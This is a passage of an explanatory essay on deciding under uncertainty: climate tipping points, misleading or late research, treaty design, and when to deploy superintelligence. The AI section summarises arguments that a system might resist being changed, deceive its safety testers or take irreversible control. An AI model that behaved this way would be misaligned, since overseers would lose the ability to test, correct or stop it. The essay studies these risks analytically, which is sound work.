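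### Crossing a threshold without noticing

The discussion so far has assumed that people notice as soon as they cross a threshold, but the effects of climate change take longer to appear. In Gerlagh and Liski's model, the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide peaks 60 to 70 years after it is emitted. They also note that sea level might take centuries to rise even if the Greenland ice sheet became unstable.

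Suppose the planner who has reached 4 units can see a crossing only after the stock has grown by another 2. Seeing no change now rules out only thresholds below 2. There is a 1-in-4 chance that the planner has already crossed the threshold, and the risk that the next unit will cross it is 1 in 8 instead of 1 in 6. If crossing is irreversible and costs 30, the next unit has an expected cost of 3.75, and the planner takes it. With immediate discovery, the expected cost was 5 and the planner stopped. The delay puts the planner in more danger but weakens the case for stopping, because stopping can't prevent a crossing that has already happened.

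*Institutional Design For Environmental Acts* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) models an extreme case of this reasoning. In the model, society may have crossed the tipping point at the outset, or the tipping point may lie at a known higher stock of pollution. Crossing it creates a constant yearly risk of catastrophe. If society is certain that it has crossed, the best policy is whatever gives the largest benefit today, because more pollution doesn't change the risk. If society is certain that the tipping point lies ahead, it should limit pollution, and more strictly as it gets closer.

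When society doesn't know whether it has crossed a tipping point, each year without a catastrophe is some evidence that it hasn't. Suppose there is an even chance that it has already crossed, and that crossing creates a 2% yearly risk of catastrophe. Ten years without a catastrophe lower the chance that it has crossed only to about 45%, and fifty years lower it to about 27%. Polluting slowly gives this evidence more time to build up before the stock of pollution reaches the higher tipping point, so if the evidence is reassuring, society can still avoid crossing that one. Guillouet and Martimort call this a "pseudo-learning effect", and in their model it makes the best policy more cautious than the risk of irreversible harm alone would.

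They also show that officials who ignore the years that have passed safely will overestimate the chance that it is already too late, and so will restrain pollution too little. A temporary cap on early pollution can then help, at least when the higher tipping point is very near or very far away. If officials instead underestimate that chance, the same reasoning can justify a minimum level of activity.

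In *A class of singular control problems with tipping points*, Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues (2025) study a similar difficulty for a natural resource whose behavior changes at an unknown level. They reformulate the problem to include both the resource's present level and the lowest level it has ever reached. A fishery that has recovered from a severe decline may therefore need a different policy from one that never declined, even if both now hold the same number of fish.

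Stopping pollution would be pointless only if the pollution caused no other harm, the consequences of crossing the threshold did not depend on further emissions, and there were no second threshold ahead. The climate meets none of these conditions. Global Tipping Points' *Prevention as a governance goal* (2023) notes that emissions cuts can slow the effects of crossing a threshold. This leaves more time to adapt.

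If a system responds slowly, society may also be able to turn back after crossing a threshold. Mongabay's *Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects* (2021) describes simple models of four climate tipping points in which change becomes irreversible only some time after warming passes the threshold. The lag is centuries for melting ice caps but may be just decades for the Amazon. The planner with a 1-in-4 chance of having already crossed would then have a strong reason to lower the stock, whereas that chance was a reason to worry less about the next unit when crossing was irreversible. The models leave out interactions between tipping points, which could shorten the time available.

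### How a warning could come

An early warning is research news, but it comes from watching the system approach its threshold. The most common method is to check whether the system is recovering more slowly from small disturbances, as many systems do when they near a tipping point. Researchers have looked for this pattern in the Atlantic's overturning circulation, the Greenland ice sheet and the Amazon.

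Suppose a share *a* of any disturbance remains after one year. Half of the disturbance disappears within a year when *a* is 0.5, but this takes almost seven years when *a* is 0.9. Disturbances also accumulate, so as *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance of the system's fluctuations rises from 1.3 to 5.3 times the variance of the yearly shocks. A researcher can look for slower recovery and larger variance in a long record. But fifty yearly observations measure a share of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.12, so a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 between one half-century and the next would be hard to distinguish from chance. The method also cannot detect in advance a sudden shock that pushes a system over a threshold it was not approaching.

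Even an unreliable warning can change the best policy. Suppose the planner at 4 has an instrument that sounds half the time when the threshold lies in the next unit, and never sounds otherwise. If it stays silent, the risk of crossing in the next unit falls from 1 in 6 to 1 in 11. If crossing is immediately visible and causes a loss of 30, the expected loss falls from 5 to about 2.7, so the planner goes on instead of stopping. An early-warning system can therefore justify higher emissions while it stays silent, but people will go too far if they take its silence as proof of safety.

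The planner must also be able to stop emitting when the alarm sounds. If existing power stations and vehicles will add two more units whatever the planner decides, an alarm that sounds one unit before the threshold comes too late, so expecting it is no reason to emit more now. A government that wants to rely on early warning therefore needs to shorten its response time, for instance by avoiding new equipment it would be unwilling to shut down.

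There may be little time to develop such systems. According to a later report by Global Tipping Points, the world could cross up to five tipping points between 1.5°C and 2°C of warming. The report also discusses the possibility of passing 1.5°C by 2030. In *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) object that the idea of tipping points oversimplifies how natural and human systems behave and conveys urgency without providing a meaningful basis for action. Their objection is strongest against policies that treat emissions below an estimated threshold as safe. In the example from 0 to 10, the planner could decide when to stop without knowing where the threshold was, but had to estimate the risk of the next unit and the loss from crossing the threshold.

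## When later information is wrong, late or unusable

Most of the models discussed so far assume that later information is correct on average, arrives before the next decision and leads to the best available response. Real governments may receive misleading reports, receive accurate ones too late, or ignore them.

The first plant example shows how much depends on these assumptions. The plant cost 8, and there was a 50% chance of damage of 20. Building now was worth 2, and waiting for perfect research was worth 4.

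### Wrong information

Suppose the research gives the right answer with probability *a*, whether or not the pollutant is harmful. A government that waits and follows the research will sometimes build a useless plant and sometimes fail to build one it needs. Waiting is then worth 8*a* − 4, which is 2.4 if the research is right 80% of the time but only 0.8 if it is right 60% of the time. The government should wait only if the research is right more than 75% of the time.

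The theory can handle errors like these as long as the government knows how common they are, but the government may trust the research too much. If it thinks the 60% research is right 90% of the time, it expects waiting to be worth 3.2, so it waits, but waiting is worth only 0.8. If the research is right only 40% of the time, following it is worth −0.8, which is worse than never building. Free information can hurt a single decision-maker only if they misunderstand how it relates to the truth.

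Climate researchers call new technical information "negative learning" when it moves scientific beliefs away from what later proves to be right. One example involves chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in spray cans and refrigerators, which destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. According to Physics Today's *The Antarctic ozone hole*, a 1982 evaluation by the US National Academy of Sciences suggested a global ozone loss of 5–9% in 100 years if CFC use kept growing at its 1977 rate. By 1984, the projected loss was only 2–4% if emissions stayed at their 1980 level. These low figures supported the many governments that had chosen to wait and learn more. In 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jon Shanklin reported that October ozone levels over Antarctica had dropped by about 30%.

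Scientists had been improving their estimates of how fast the relevant gases react with each other. But their models generally left out reactions on the surfaces of particles, which they had assumed were too slow to matter. So they grew more certain about part of the chemistry while missing the reactions that caused the ozone hole. *Learning about ozone depletion* (2008) warns that science is especially likely to mislead policymakers when it combines limited observations with simplified models of a complex system.

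A simulation with DICE estimates the possible cost of such a mistake in climate policy. Once warming passes 1°C, a feedback unknown to the planner starts to amplify it, eventually adding about 40%. The planner revises its estimate of climate sensitivity every decade from 2000 to 2040. Because it attributes the extra warming to the wrong cause, it usually overestimates the sensitivity but still underestimates future warming. Its forecasts for 100 years ahead get worse as it collects more data. The planner cuts emissions too little until it discovers the feedback in 2100, at an expected cost of $1.1 trillion in lost consumption (present value, in 1995 dollars).

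If the missing feedback reduces warming instead, the planner cuts emissions too much, but the expected loss is only about $10 billion. The two feedbacks differ in strength, so the difference in losses doesn't by itself show which mistake is worse. The larger figure also depends on nobody finding the error for a century. Still, the results suggest that a government should keep some ability to change its policy even after it receives the information it was waiting for.

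Negative learning can also concern the cost of a solution. In the mid-1970s, even the US Atomic Energy Commission's most conservative forecast overestimated American nuclear capacity in 2000 by a factor of more than eight. A government that trusted this forecast and so put off other ways of replacing coal would have waited for power stations that were never built.

### Late information

Now suppose that the research is perfect, but each year of delay makes another 4% of the original damage unavoidable.

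| Research reports after | Damage unavoidable by then | Value of waiting | Value of building now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 20% | 4 | 2 |
| 10 years | 40% | 2 | 2 |
| 15 years | 60% | 0 | 2 |

After 15 years, a plant costing 8 could prevent only 8 in damage, so even conclusive proof of harm would be worth nothing for preventing it. The proof might still help people adapt, as it would if they learned they had already crossed a threshold.

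In this example, building without an answer is worth 2 today, 1 after two and a half years and nothing after five. A government therefore can't wait five years for the research and count on building anyway if it still has no answer. To get much value from building without an answer, it has to build well before the research is due.

Learning about climate feedbacks from the temperature record can take many decades, so some answers could come much too late. The prospect of learning more later is therefore a weak argument for delay unless someone can estimate when that will happen and how much of the harm will still be preventable by then.

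### A successor who does not respond

Even correct and timely research has no value if the government won't act on it. If a later government acts on the research with probability *r*, waiting for it is worth 4*r*, and building now is better when *r* is below one half.

The same doubt can weaken the case for acting early. The plant that cost 12 was worth building only because the government could recover half the cost after good news. If a later government might keep the plant open anyway, and would close it after good news only with probability *r*, building is worth −2 + 3*r*, which is positive only if *r* is above two thirds.

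*Optimists, Pessimists, and the Precautionary Principle* studies a two-period model of irreversible decisions by people who differ in how optimistic they are. The precautionary principle applies more often in this model if the same person decides in both periods. This makes sense because keeping options open is less attractive if someone with different views will choose among them.

Small defects can also add up. For the plant costing 8, each of these changes on its own lowers the value of waiting from 4 to 3.2:

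- The research is right 90% of the time.
- It arrives after seven years instead of five.
- The later government has an 80% chance of responding.

Waiting is still better than building now in each case alone, but when all three are combined, waiting is worth 1.98, slightly less than the 2 from building now.

### Why competitors and countries may not wait

Companies in a competitive market are also unlikely to take precautions on their own. Suppose a company can launch a product now for a profit of 10, but there is a 50% chance that the product will prove harmful and cost the company 14 in compensation. Launching now is worth 3 on average. Waiting for safety results and launching only if they are good is worth 5. If there is also a 50% chance that a rival will take the market in the meantime, waiting is worth only 2.5, so the company launches now. Rival AI developers may face similar pressure.

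If the company were liable for only 4 of the 14, it would launch even after proof of harm, so it would have no reason to wait for the results.

A global pollutant creates a similar problem for countries, because a country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost and shares the benefit with everyone. Other countries may also respond by emitting more. Suppose that two countries each value their first unit of emissions at 10 and each further unit at 1 less than the one before, and that each suffers damage equal to half the square of their total emissions. Acting separately, each emits 3.33. If one cuts its emissions to 1.33, the other raises its own to 4.33, which offsets half the cut. With nine other countries instead of one, the offset is 90%, so the others would emit most of what a country held back to keep its later options open. This offset occurs only because each additional unit of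 emissions does more harm than the one before.

### Learning before signing an agreement

Countries can try to solve this problem with a treaty, but it's unclear whether they should learn more before negotiating. *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Kolstad, 2003) quotes a 2001 letter in which US President George W. Bush opposed the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, partly because of "the incomplete state of scientific knowledge". The European Commission's delegation in Washington accepted that uncertainty remained but called for urgent action.

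Scholars also disagree about whether uncertainty makes it harder for countries to reach agreements. The economist Richard Cooper studied the history of treaties on communicable diseases and concluded that countries cooperate only once they have resolved most of the uncertainty. The political scientist Oran Young argued that countries may agree more easily before they know who will gain and who will lose. Kolstad's *Piercing the Veil of Uncertainty in Transboundary Pollution Agreements* supports Young's conclusion with a simple model. He measures the difficulty of reaching an agreement by the side payments required, and finds that uncertainty makes agreement easier.

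In *Learning and international environmental agreements*, Kolstad and Ulph (2008) combine and extend Kolstad's 2007 model and an earlier one by Ulph. They assume that the uncertain damage is the same for every country, so learning about it does not create winners and losers. Even so, learning usually leaves the countries worse off.

An example with ten identical countries shows why. A country that pollutes gains 1, but every country, including the polluter, loses 0.3 from that pollution if damage is mild or 0.8 if it is severe. The chance of mild damage is 70%. A country acting alone always pollutes because its gain is larger than its own share of the harm, even though all ten would be better off if they all stopped.

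Countries first decide whether to join an agreement. The members then do what is best for them as a group, so they stop polluting only if each member's pollution harms the group by at least 1, the amount that member gains from polluting. This takes four members if damage is mild and two if it is severe. A larger agreement would not last, because a member could leave and gain 1 from polluting while the others kept abating. With exactly the required number, nobody leaves, because if one member did, they would all pollute.

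| When countries learn how severe the damage is | Members | Expected total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| After all decisions | 3 | −24.5 |
| Before deciding whether to join | 4 if mild, 2 if severe | −25.2 |
| After joining but before choosing emissions, small agreement | 2 | −30.8 |
| After joining but before choosing emissions, large agreement | 4 | −21.0 |

The total is −35 with no agreement. Learning before joining raises expected membership from 3 to 3.4 but lowers the expected benefit, because bad news shrinks the agreement and emissions then rise when pollution does the most harm.

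If countries learn after joining, an agreement of two is always stable. It is the worst of the four outcomes because its members abate only if damage is severe. The agreement of four in the last row is the exception to the pessimistic result. A country that leaves it gains 1. If damage is mild, the other three respond by polluting as well, and the country that left loses 1.2. If damage is severe, the others continue to abate and it loses only 0.8. Its expected loss of 1.08 exceeds its gain, so it stays. This agreement is stable only if mild damage is likely enough, with a probability of at least 50% in the example.

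The model makes information look less valuable than it usually is. All ten countries acting together would want to stop polluting whether damage was mild or severe, so learning the severity can't improve the best plan and can only change who joins an agreement. Kolstad and Ulph chose this design to isolate the effect on agreements. They report that Rob Dellink and colleagues, who first tested the result in an empirical model, found limited support for it.

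The countries in the model are also risk-neutral. Finus, Pintassilgo and Ulph (2012) extend it to risk-averse countries, since severe climate damage would affect many countries at once and they could do little to share the risk. In the example, risk aversion could reverse the result. Suppose that countries expecting no news are so risk-averse that they act as if the chance of severe damage were 45% instead of 30%. Two members are then enough to make abatement worthwhile, so the agreement shrinks from three members to two and the expected total falls to −28, which is worse than the −25.2 from learning before joining.

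### Committing to a response in advance

If the main problem is that nobody will act on the information, a government can restore much of the value of waiting by committing now to a rule for responding to it. For the plant costing 8, a rule that raises the chance of a response from 50% to 90% raises the value of waiting from 2 to 3.6. A rule can't make up for research that arrives too late, and it increases the loss from research that is usually wrong. If the research is right only 40% of the time, a government that always follows it loses twice as much as one that follows it half the time.

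A useful rule must therefore specify what evidence will trigger a response and who will judge that evidence. A rule that tied CFC limits to projected ozone loss might have loosened the limits in the early 1980s, just before the ozone hole was discovered. Measured ozone would have been a safer trigger for tightening them, although measurements can show a loss only after it has begun. Using both projections and measurements would give some protection if either failed.

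The rule also needs a date by which the government will act if it still has no clear answer, and that date must be early enough for action to be worthwhile. The response must be ready, with the money, permits and legal powers in place. Finally, a later government must lose something if it abandons the rule, because otherwise the rule is only a prediction about what that government will do.

Countries also have to commit to each other. Ulph, in *International environmental agreements, uncertainty and learning*, distinguishes agreements that countries join for all periods from those where they decide again in each period. The agreement of four in the last row of the table has to be one that countries join for all periods, because its members must still belong when the news arrives. Even if countries join early, they could end up in the agreement of two instead.

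A clause that cancels the treaty if it has fewer than four members would rule out the smaller agreement. A country that left an agreement of four would then lose 1.8 on average and gain only 1. If the treaty required all ten countries, each would have a reason to stay. But Kolstad points out that a threat to dissolve a treaty may not be credible, because the remaining members would want to do the best they could without the country that left. In the example, the threat is least credible when damage is severe, because the three remaining members would then want to keep abating.

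A permanent commitment may also discourage countries from joining. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* argues that countries may refuse to commit if they expect changing circumstances to alter what they gain, and that a fixed term can insure them against this. In a random sample of international agreements, fixed terms were more common where uncertainty was greater. For a treaty meant to respond to new evidence, the term has to run past the date the evidence is due, so that members can't leave as soon as they see bad news.

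## Catastrophe and delay as permanent losses in advanced AI

In the climate models, a government that chooses badly usually ends up with too much carbon dioxide or too many power stations. A bad choice about advanced AI could do far more harm. Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. Whoever controls such a system will have to decide whether to deploy or restrain it. Deploying it might cause an irreversible catastrophe, while restraining it might let people die whom it could have saved. The climate case suggests asking, for both choices, what people would lose, how much of it they could recover, and what they would learn by waiting.

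### A failure that nobody can correct

The worst possible results of deployment are human extinction and a permanent loss of control, in which people survive but can no longer decide their own future. *Managing AI Risks* (2023), a consensus paper whose co-authors include Stuart Russell and Daniel Kahneman, warns of an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers it far from certain that a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone. Any survivors, however, might have no way to regain control.

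In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the best-known argument that correction would be impossible. It concerns alignment, or making a system pursue the goals its developers intend. According to *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book, developers have to align a system before it can kill them or resist being changed. The alignment then has to hold once the system can do either, and developers can't safely test in advance whether it will.

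Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to making a co-worker the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would be a safe dictator of a country. The townspeople can still beat him up, so his good behavior is little evidence of what he would do with an army. Developers could try to trick a system into believing it had a chance to seize power, but a system that falls for the trick is less capable than one that would recognize a real chance, so they would again be testing the wrong system.

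If this is right, a developer who learns that a system is dangerous after deploying it can't use that knowledge, just as a planner who had paved the forest couldn't use news about it. Expected learning then favors restraint. However, the same argument limits what a developer can learn by waiting, because only systems that couldn't take over can be tested safely. Waiting would help mainly by giving researchers time to develop a theory that predicts how more capable systems behave. Adler points out in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Yudkowsky and Soares think people could solve alignment with enough trial and error, and that they want superintelligence to exist eventually.

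Other researchers think developers can learn from failures as they go. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that fewer people now expect to have to get alignment right on the first try, because companies have released a series of gradually more capable models. Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at the AI company Anthropic, argues that safeguards can improve along with the models. Gradual progress makes each test more relevant to the next system. But a later system may still be able to prevent correction, and past tests are reassuring only if the step to that system is small.

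A review in Lawfare argues that the risk of extinction depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. Yudkowsky and Soares argue more convincingly that such a failure would be permanent than that it is likely.

Bostrom expects researchers to make the fastest progress on safety once they have the actual system and can study it before deployment. In his model of testing, a system with a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe passes a test 90% of the time. Suppose a developer thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 95%. After one pass, the developer can be about 95% sure that the risk is 10%. But if the two possibilities are 10% and 20%, a pass raises confidence in the lower figure only from 50% to 53%. Tests like these can identify a terrible system but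 can't show that a system is safe enough. They reveal even less if the system can deceive its testers. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, considers this problem serious enough to make current safety tests circular.

### Sorting the costs of delay

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that worked as intended could cure disease and reverse aging. Delay could also deprive people of income and new discoveries and expose them for longer to dangers such as war and engineered diseases. Some of these losses would be easier to recover later than others.

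| Cost of delay | What people could recover later | When it counts as a cost of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Nothing | The system would have prevented them in time |
| Lost income | Some, if later growth makes up for it | The system would have raised incomes and people would have shared in the gains |
| Later discoveries | Most of the long-run benefit | Nobody makes them sooner by other means |
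| Exposure to other dangers | Everything if no disaster happens, perhaps nothing if one does | The system would have reduced these dangers |
| A permanent ban | Nothing unless someone lifts it | The delay makes a ban more likely |

Suppose a discovery would bring benefits worth 100 a year forever, and society discounts the future at 3% a year. Making the discovery ten years later loses about a quarter of its present value, while never making it loses all of it. For society, the ten-year delay is mostly a postponement. But a patient who dies in the ninth year gets nothing from a cure that arrives in the tenth, so adding up benefits across society can hide permanent losses to individuals.

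Bostrom suggests two ways a short pause could become a permanent ban. People tend to give extra weight to immediate risks, so each time the launch date arrives, they may decide to put it off again. The people in charge may also always be healthy enough to prefer waiting, even if each person's preferences stay consistent over time. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, unless a single country or international body controlled the decision.

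A ban also differs from extinction because people could later lift it. If the chance of repeal were 10% each decade, the ban would have about a 65% chance of ending within a century. A century's delay might matter little to humanity's long-term future, but almost everyone alive when the ban began would have died by the time it ended, so their loss would be permanent.

An attempt to pause can also do harm besides losing time. Bostrom notes that a pause that comes too early could make people less willing to pause later, when it would help more. Enforcing a long pause might require powerful surveillance and policing that outlast the danger. If computer hardware kept improving during the pause, AI could make a sudden, more dangerous jump when the pause ended. Development might also move to less cautious countries or companies. These harms depend on how the pause works. A leading company that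 delayed its own release by a few months would avoid most of them.

### When a death counts as a cost of delay

The 170,000 deaths a day are roughly the most that a day's delay could cause. A death counts toward that loss only if the system would have produced a treatment in time to save that person, the treatment would have reached them, and less dangerous technology could not have provided it.

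Delaying superintelligence can do harm even if the treatments it finds need years of clinical trials. Suppose superintelligence would find treatments that prevent a third of all deaths, and that testing and distributing them takes eight years. Deploying it today would then prevent none of the roughly 500 million deaths in the next eight years. A five-year delay would still result in about 100 million more deaths, the same number as if the treatments were available immediately, but these deaths would occur between 8 and 13 years from now instead of in the next five years.

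The number is smaller if trials are the main obstacle to new medicine. If hospitals already have more promising drugs than they can test, finding further drugs sooner saves few lives. Superintelligence could still help by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail.

Bostrom concedes that systems just short of superintelligence probably wouldn't lower death rates quickly, since many treatments need extensive trials and then more time to reach patients worldwide. But in his models, mortality falls as soon as someone successfully deploys superintelligence. These are hard to reconcile unless superintelligence could greatly shorten the trials, which may be difficult because some side effects appear only after years of use.

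Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* is an interview with the physician Emilia Javorsky, who disputes the promise that superintelligence will cure cancer. She works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so she is not neutral, but she also thinks that AI could transform medicine if it is built in the right way. If she is right, more specialized systems could prevent many of the deaths that seem to count against restraint. Readers commenting on *The costs of caution*, an essay about what would be lost if AI progress slowed, similarly argue that caution about general-purpose models need not delay other useful AI. One adds that many existing cures still don't reach the poor.

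The limits placed on a dangerous system may also make it less useful to medicine than a weaker one. The cancer researcher Emma Pierson gives an example in *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (2026). Anthropic feared that people would use its model Fable 5 to develop biological weapons, so it released the model with most basic biology questions blocked. Anthropic called the block temporary, but it made the model far less useful for cancer research than its predecessors. While such limits last, deploying a more capable model does little to bring treatments forward.

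In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares raise a more basic objection, that superintelligence would kill the same people who would die because of delay. This answers the argument against delay only if catastrophe is nearly certain. If its probability is 20%, delay still loses, in expectation, four-fifths of the lives that a working system would save.

### How much delay a lower risk is worth

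People who agree on all these facts may still disagree about how long to wait, because they value outcomes differently. An impersonal view counts everyone who might come to exist, and a person-affecting view counts only people who already exist.

Bostrom (2003) argues in *Astronomical Waste* that, on an impersonal view, reducing existential risk matters more than speeding up progress. Even his most conservative estimate implies that each second of delay in settling the surrounding galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of even a few decades would lose only a tiny part of the possible future, while extinction would lose all of it. Bostrom concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. For instance, if the future would last a billion years and each year were equally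 valuable, 1% of it would be 10 million years.

On this view, the deaths of existing people hardly affect the calculation, but other permanent losses do. Bostrom defined existential risks to include anything that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential, which would include a permanent ban on advanced AI. Suppose a pause lowers the risk from AI by 3 percentage points but adds 1 point of risk from other existential dangers and a 1% chance of a permanent ban. If the ban would forfeit nearly all of humanity's potential, the pause lowers total existential risk by only about 1 point.

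The person-affecting view gives a very different exchange rate between delay and extinction risk. With 8 billion people alive, lowering that risk by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average. The table shows how long a delay would have to be to cause existing people an equal loss, leaving out income and quality of life.

| Whose lives count, and what the system would do | Delay worth a one-point fall in extinction risk |
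|---|---|
| Everyone who might ever exist | Over 10 million years |
| Existing people, if the system would end disease and aging at once | About 1.3 years |
| Existing people, if it would prevent a tenth of deaths and add ten years to each life saved | About 50 years |

The second row assumes that the system would prevent all 62 million deaths a year and that everyone would gain equally long lives. The last row uses Bostrom's figure of 40 years for the average remaining life without superintelligence. The answer therefore varies by a factor of about 40 depending on what the system could do for medicine, even among people who share the person-affecting view. How long they should wait also depends on how quickly safety work lowers the risk.

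The value of waiting also depends on what people learn from it. Bostrom assumes that people could live another 1,400 years on average if superintelligence kept death rates as low as those of healthy 20-year-olds. A test that only stopped a dangerous launch would save existing people their remaining 40 years, while research that made the same system safe would give them 1,400. On this view, research into how to fix a system is worth much more than research that only detects the danger, unless detection leads to a repair.

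*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* argues that people can't predict effects in the distant future well enough to accept devastating losses now for their sake. This is a good objection to most detailed long-term plans but a weaker one here, because it is very predictable that no humans will live after human extinction. It is harder to predict whether the AI systems that replaced them would have lives of value. Bostrom's 2003 definition concerns the end of intelligent life that originated on Earth, which could include such systems, so on some impersonal views a takeover by AI might not lose everything.

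### Descendants and consent

Bostrom's 2026 paper considers only existing people and leaves the impersonal view for later work. In its simplest comparison, deploying superintelligence immediately gives them a longer expected life than never deploying it if the chance that deployment kills everyone is below 97%. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that existing people care about more than their own well-being. Bostrom allows for concern about relatives but argues that it roughly cancels out, since grandparents may want to wait for the sake of their grandchildren, who may want to hurry for the sake of their grandparents. Häggström replies that this argument covers only concern for people alive today, and that he also cares about future generations. Someone who holds a person-affecting view can still count that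 concern, because extinction would defeat something that existing people want.

Häggström also doubts that most people would accept a large risk of dying soon in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000, though this is a guess and he cites no survey. Individual preferences vary. Bostrom expects people who are old, sick or poor to have more reason to prefer an early launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. But Pierson, who has a genetic mutation that puts her at high risk of cancer and would benefit if AI cured it, wants progress to slow down.

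Another objection is that nobody has asked the people at risk for their consent. Häggström (2025) acknowledges that medical consent is a poor model for this decision. If everyone on Earth had a veto, no large project could go ahead, but without a veto, some people would bear the risk against their will. He therefore asks for democratic consent from well-informed voters in elections where AI risk is a central issue.

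In the same paper, Häggström warns against applying an acceptable level of risk to each new model separately, because the risks add up. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development. If developers treated 2% as acceptable for each new model, the total risk would pass 50% after 35 releases.

Delay also imposes losses on people who haven't agreed to them, including patients who will die before a vote. But voters can still end a temporary pause, while they could not reverse a failed deployment.

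## Models of how long to wait before deploying advanced AI

For people alive today, a one-percentage-point fall in extinction risk could be worth about 1.3 years of delay if superintelligence would immediately end disease and aging. To choose a launch date, a planner also needs to know how quickly waiting lowers the risk. Most models of this choice leave out expected learning. In those that include it, learning can favor either a longer or a shorter wait.

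### A launch date worked out by hand

Suppose that launching superintelligence today would kill everyone with probability *r*₀. Safety research lowers this risk at a rate *g*, so a launch after *t* years carries a risk of *r*₀e^(−*gt*). Meanwhile, people die at a rate *m*. A successful launch ends most deaths, and to keep things simple we can ignore the value of life before it. A planner who cares about existing people then wants as many of them as possible to live through a successful launch. Each person's chance of doing so is

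e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *r*₀e^(−*gt*)).

Another year of research lowers the risk by about *g* times its present level. But in that year a share *m* of people die who would have survived a successful launch. The gain and the loss are equal when

risk at launch = *m*/(*m* + *g*).

If the risk is already below this level, the planner should launch at once. Otherwise the planner should wait until the risk falls that far. With *m* at 2.5% a year and *r*₀ at 50%, the formula gives these results:

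| Rate of safety progress (*g*) | Highest risk worth accepting | Best wait | Chance of living through a successful launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 71% | None | 50% |
| 5% a year | 33% | 8.1 years | 54% |
| 10% a year | 20% | 9.2 years | 64% |
| 50% a year | 4.8% | 4.7 years | 85% |
| 200% a year | 1.2% | 1.9 years | 94% |

Very slow and very fast research progress both shorten the wait. When progress is slow, a year of research prevents fewer deaths than a year of delay causes. When it is fast, the research is soon finished. The longest wait, a little over nine years, comes at a rate of progress of about 8.5%.

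The rule sets a level of risk rather than a date, so a planner who repeats the calculation a year later will get the same launch date if research has gone as expected and the death rate hasn't changed.

### Which losses count while waiting

The best wait depends heavily on *m*. The 2.5% figure comes from Bostrom, who assumes that people have an average of 40 years left and a constant risk of dying each year. But only about 0.8% of the world's population dies each year (62 million of 8 billion people). Most people's risk is low now and rises as they age, so a constant 2.5% makes a short delay look about three times as deadly as it would be.

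A planner who cares about humanity's survival, rather than that of existing people, can use the same formula with a different rate. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), Binder considers when to launch a superintelligence that could protect humanity from other dangers, such as engineered diseases and nuclear war. Waiting longer increases the chance that one of these dangers causes extinction first. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would raise the chance of success by a proportion equal to the yearly risk of extinction from other causes.

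The next table keeps *r*₀ at 50% and *g* at 10% and changes only the yearly loss from waiting.

| Loss from waiting | Yearly rate | Highest risk worth accepting | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of someone with 10 years left on average | 10% | 50% | None |
| Death of someone with 40 years left on average | 2.5% | 20% | 9 years |
| Death at the present world rate | 0.8% | 7% | 19 years |
| Human extinction from other causes | 0.1% | 1% | 39 years |

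Replacing 2.5% with the present world death rate doubles the wait. The true answer for existing people is somewhat less than 19 years, because their death rate will rise as they age. The last row uses an invented extinction rate, and nobody knows the real one. Still, Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

Binder also warns that selfish actors would accept larger risks, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. Suppose a government faces a 1% yearly chance of destruction in a war, and so would launch advanced AI once its existential risk fell to 9%. A new technique lowers the risk from 12% to 8%, and the government launches at once, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk was 1%. Without the technique, the government would still have launched in less than three years, when the risk reached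 9%, so the technique does harm only if something, such as a treaty, would have stopped the government in the meantime.

Bostrom considers how to weigh people with different amounts of life left. Giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the wait, since they have more reason to want an early launch. If living past about seventy added little to a life, the wait would be much longer, because the old would gain little from a launch and the young could lose a lot. Bostrom rejects this view, citing a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

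### From a 97% cut-off to a wait of a few years

Bostrom's best-known number, the 97% risk below which launching now beats never launching, takes one line to derive. If *x* is the chance that a launch kills everyone, launching gives existing people a longer expected life when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

Life expectancy would be 1,400 years if everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the cut-off would be 33%.

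The 97% figure also depends on the planner having no option to wait for safer systems. With that option, an immediate launch is best only at much lower risks: in Bostrom's timing model, below about 19% if research removes 10% of the risk each year, and below about 3% if it removes half each year.

This model adds two things to the hand calculation. It counts the years that people live before the launch, and it allows for some deaths after a successful one. If *m*₁ is the death rate after the launch, the highest risk worth accepting is

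(*m* − *m*₁)/(*m* + *g*).

The result changes little if superintelligence almost, but not entirely, ends death. But if it lowered the death rate only from 2.5% to 2.25%, the planner would accept a risk of just 2%. With *r*₀ at 50% and *g* at 10%, the best wait would be 32 years instead of 9. The short waits depend on a medical breakthrough reaching nearly everyone soon after launch.

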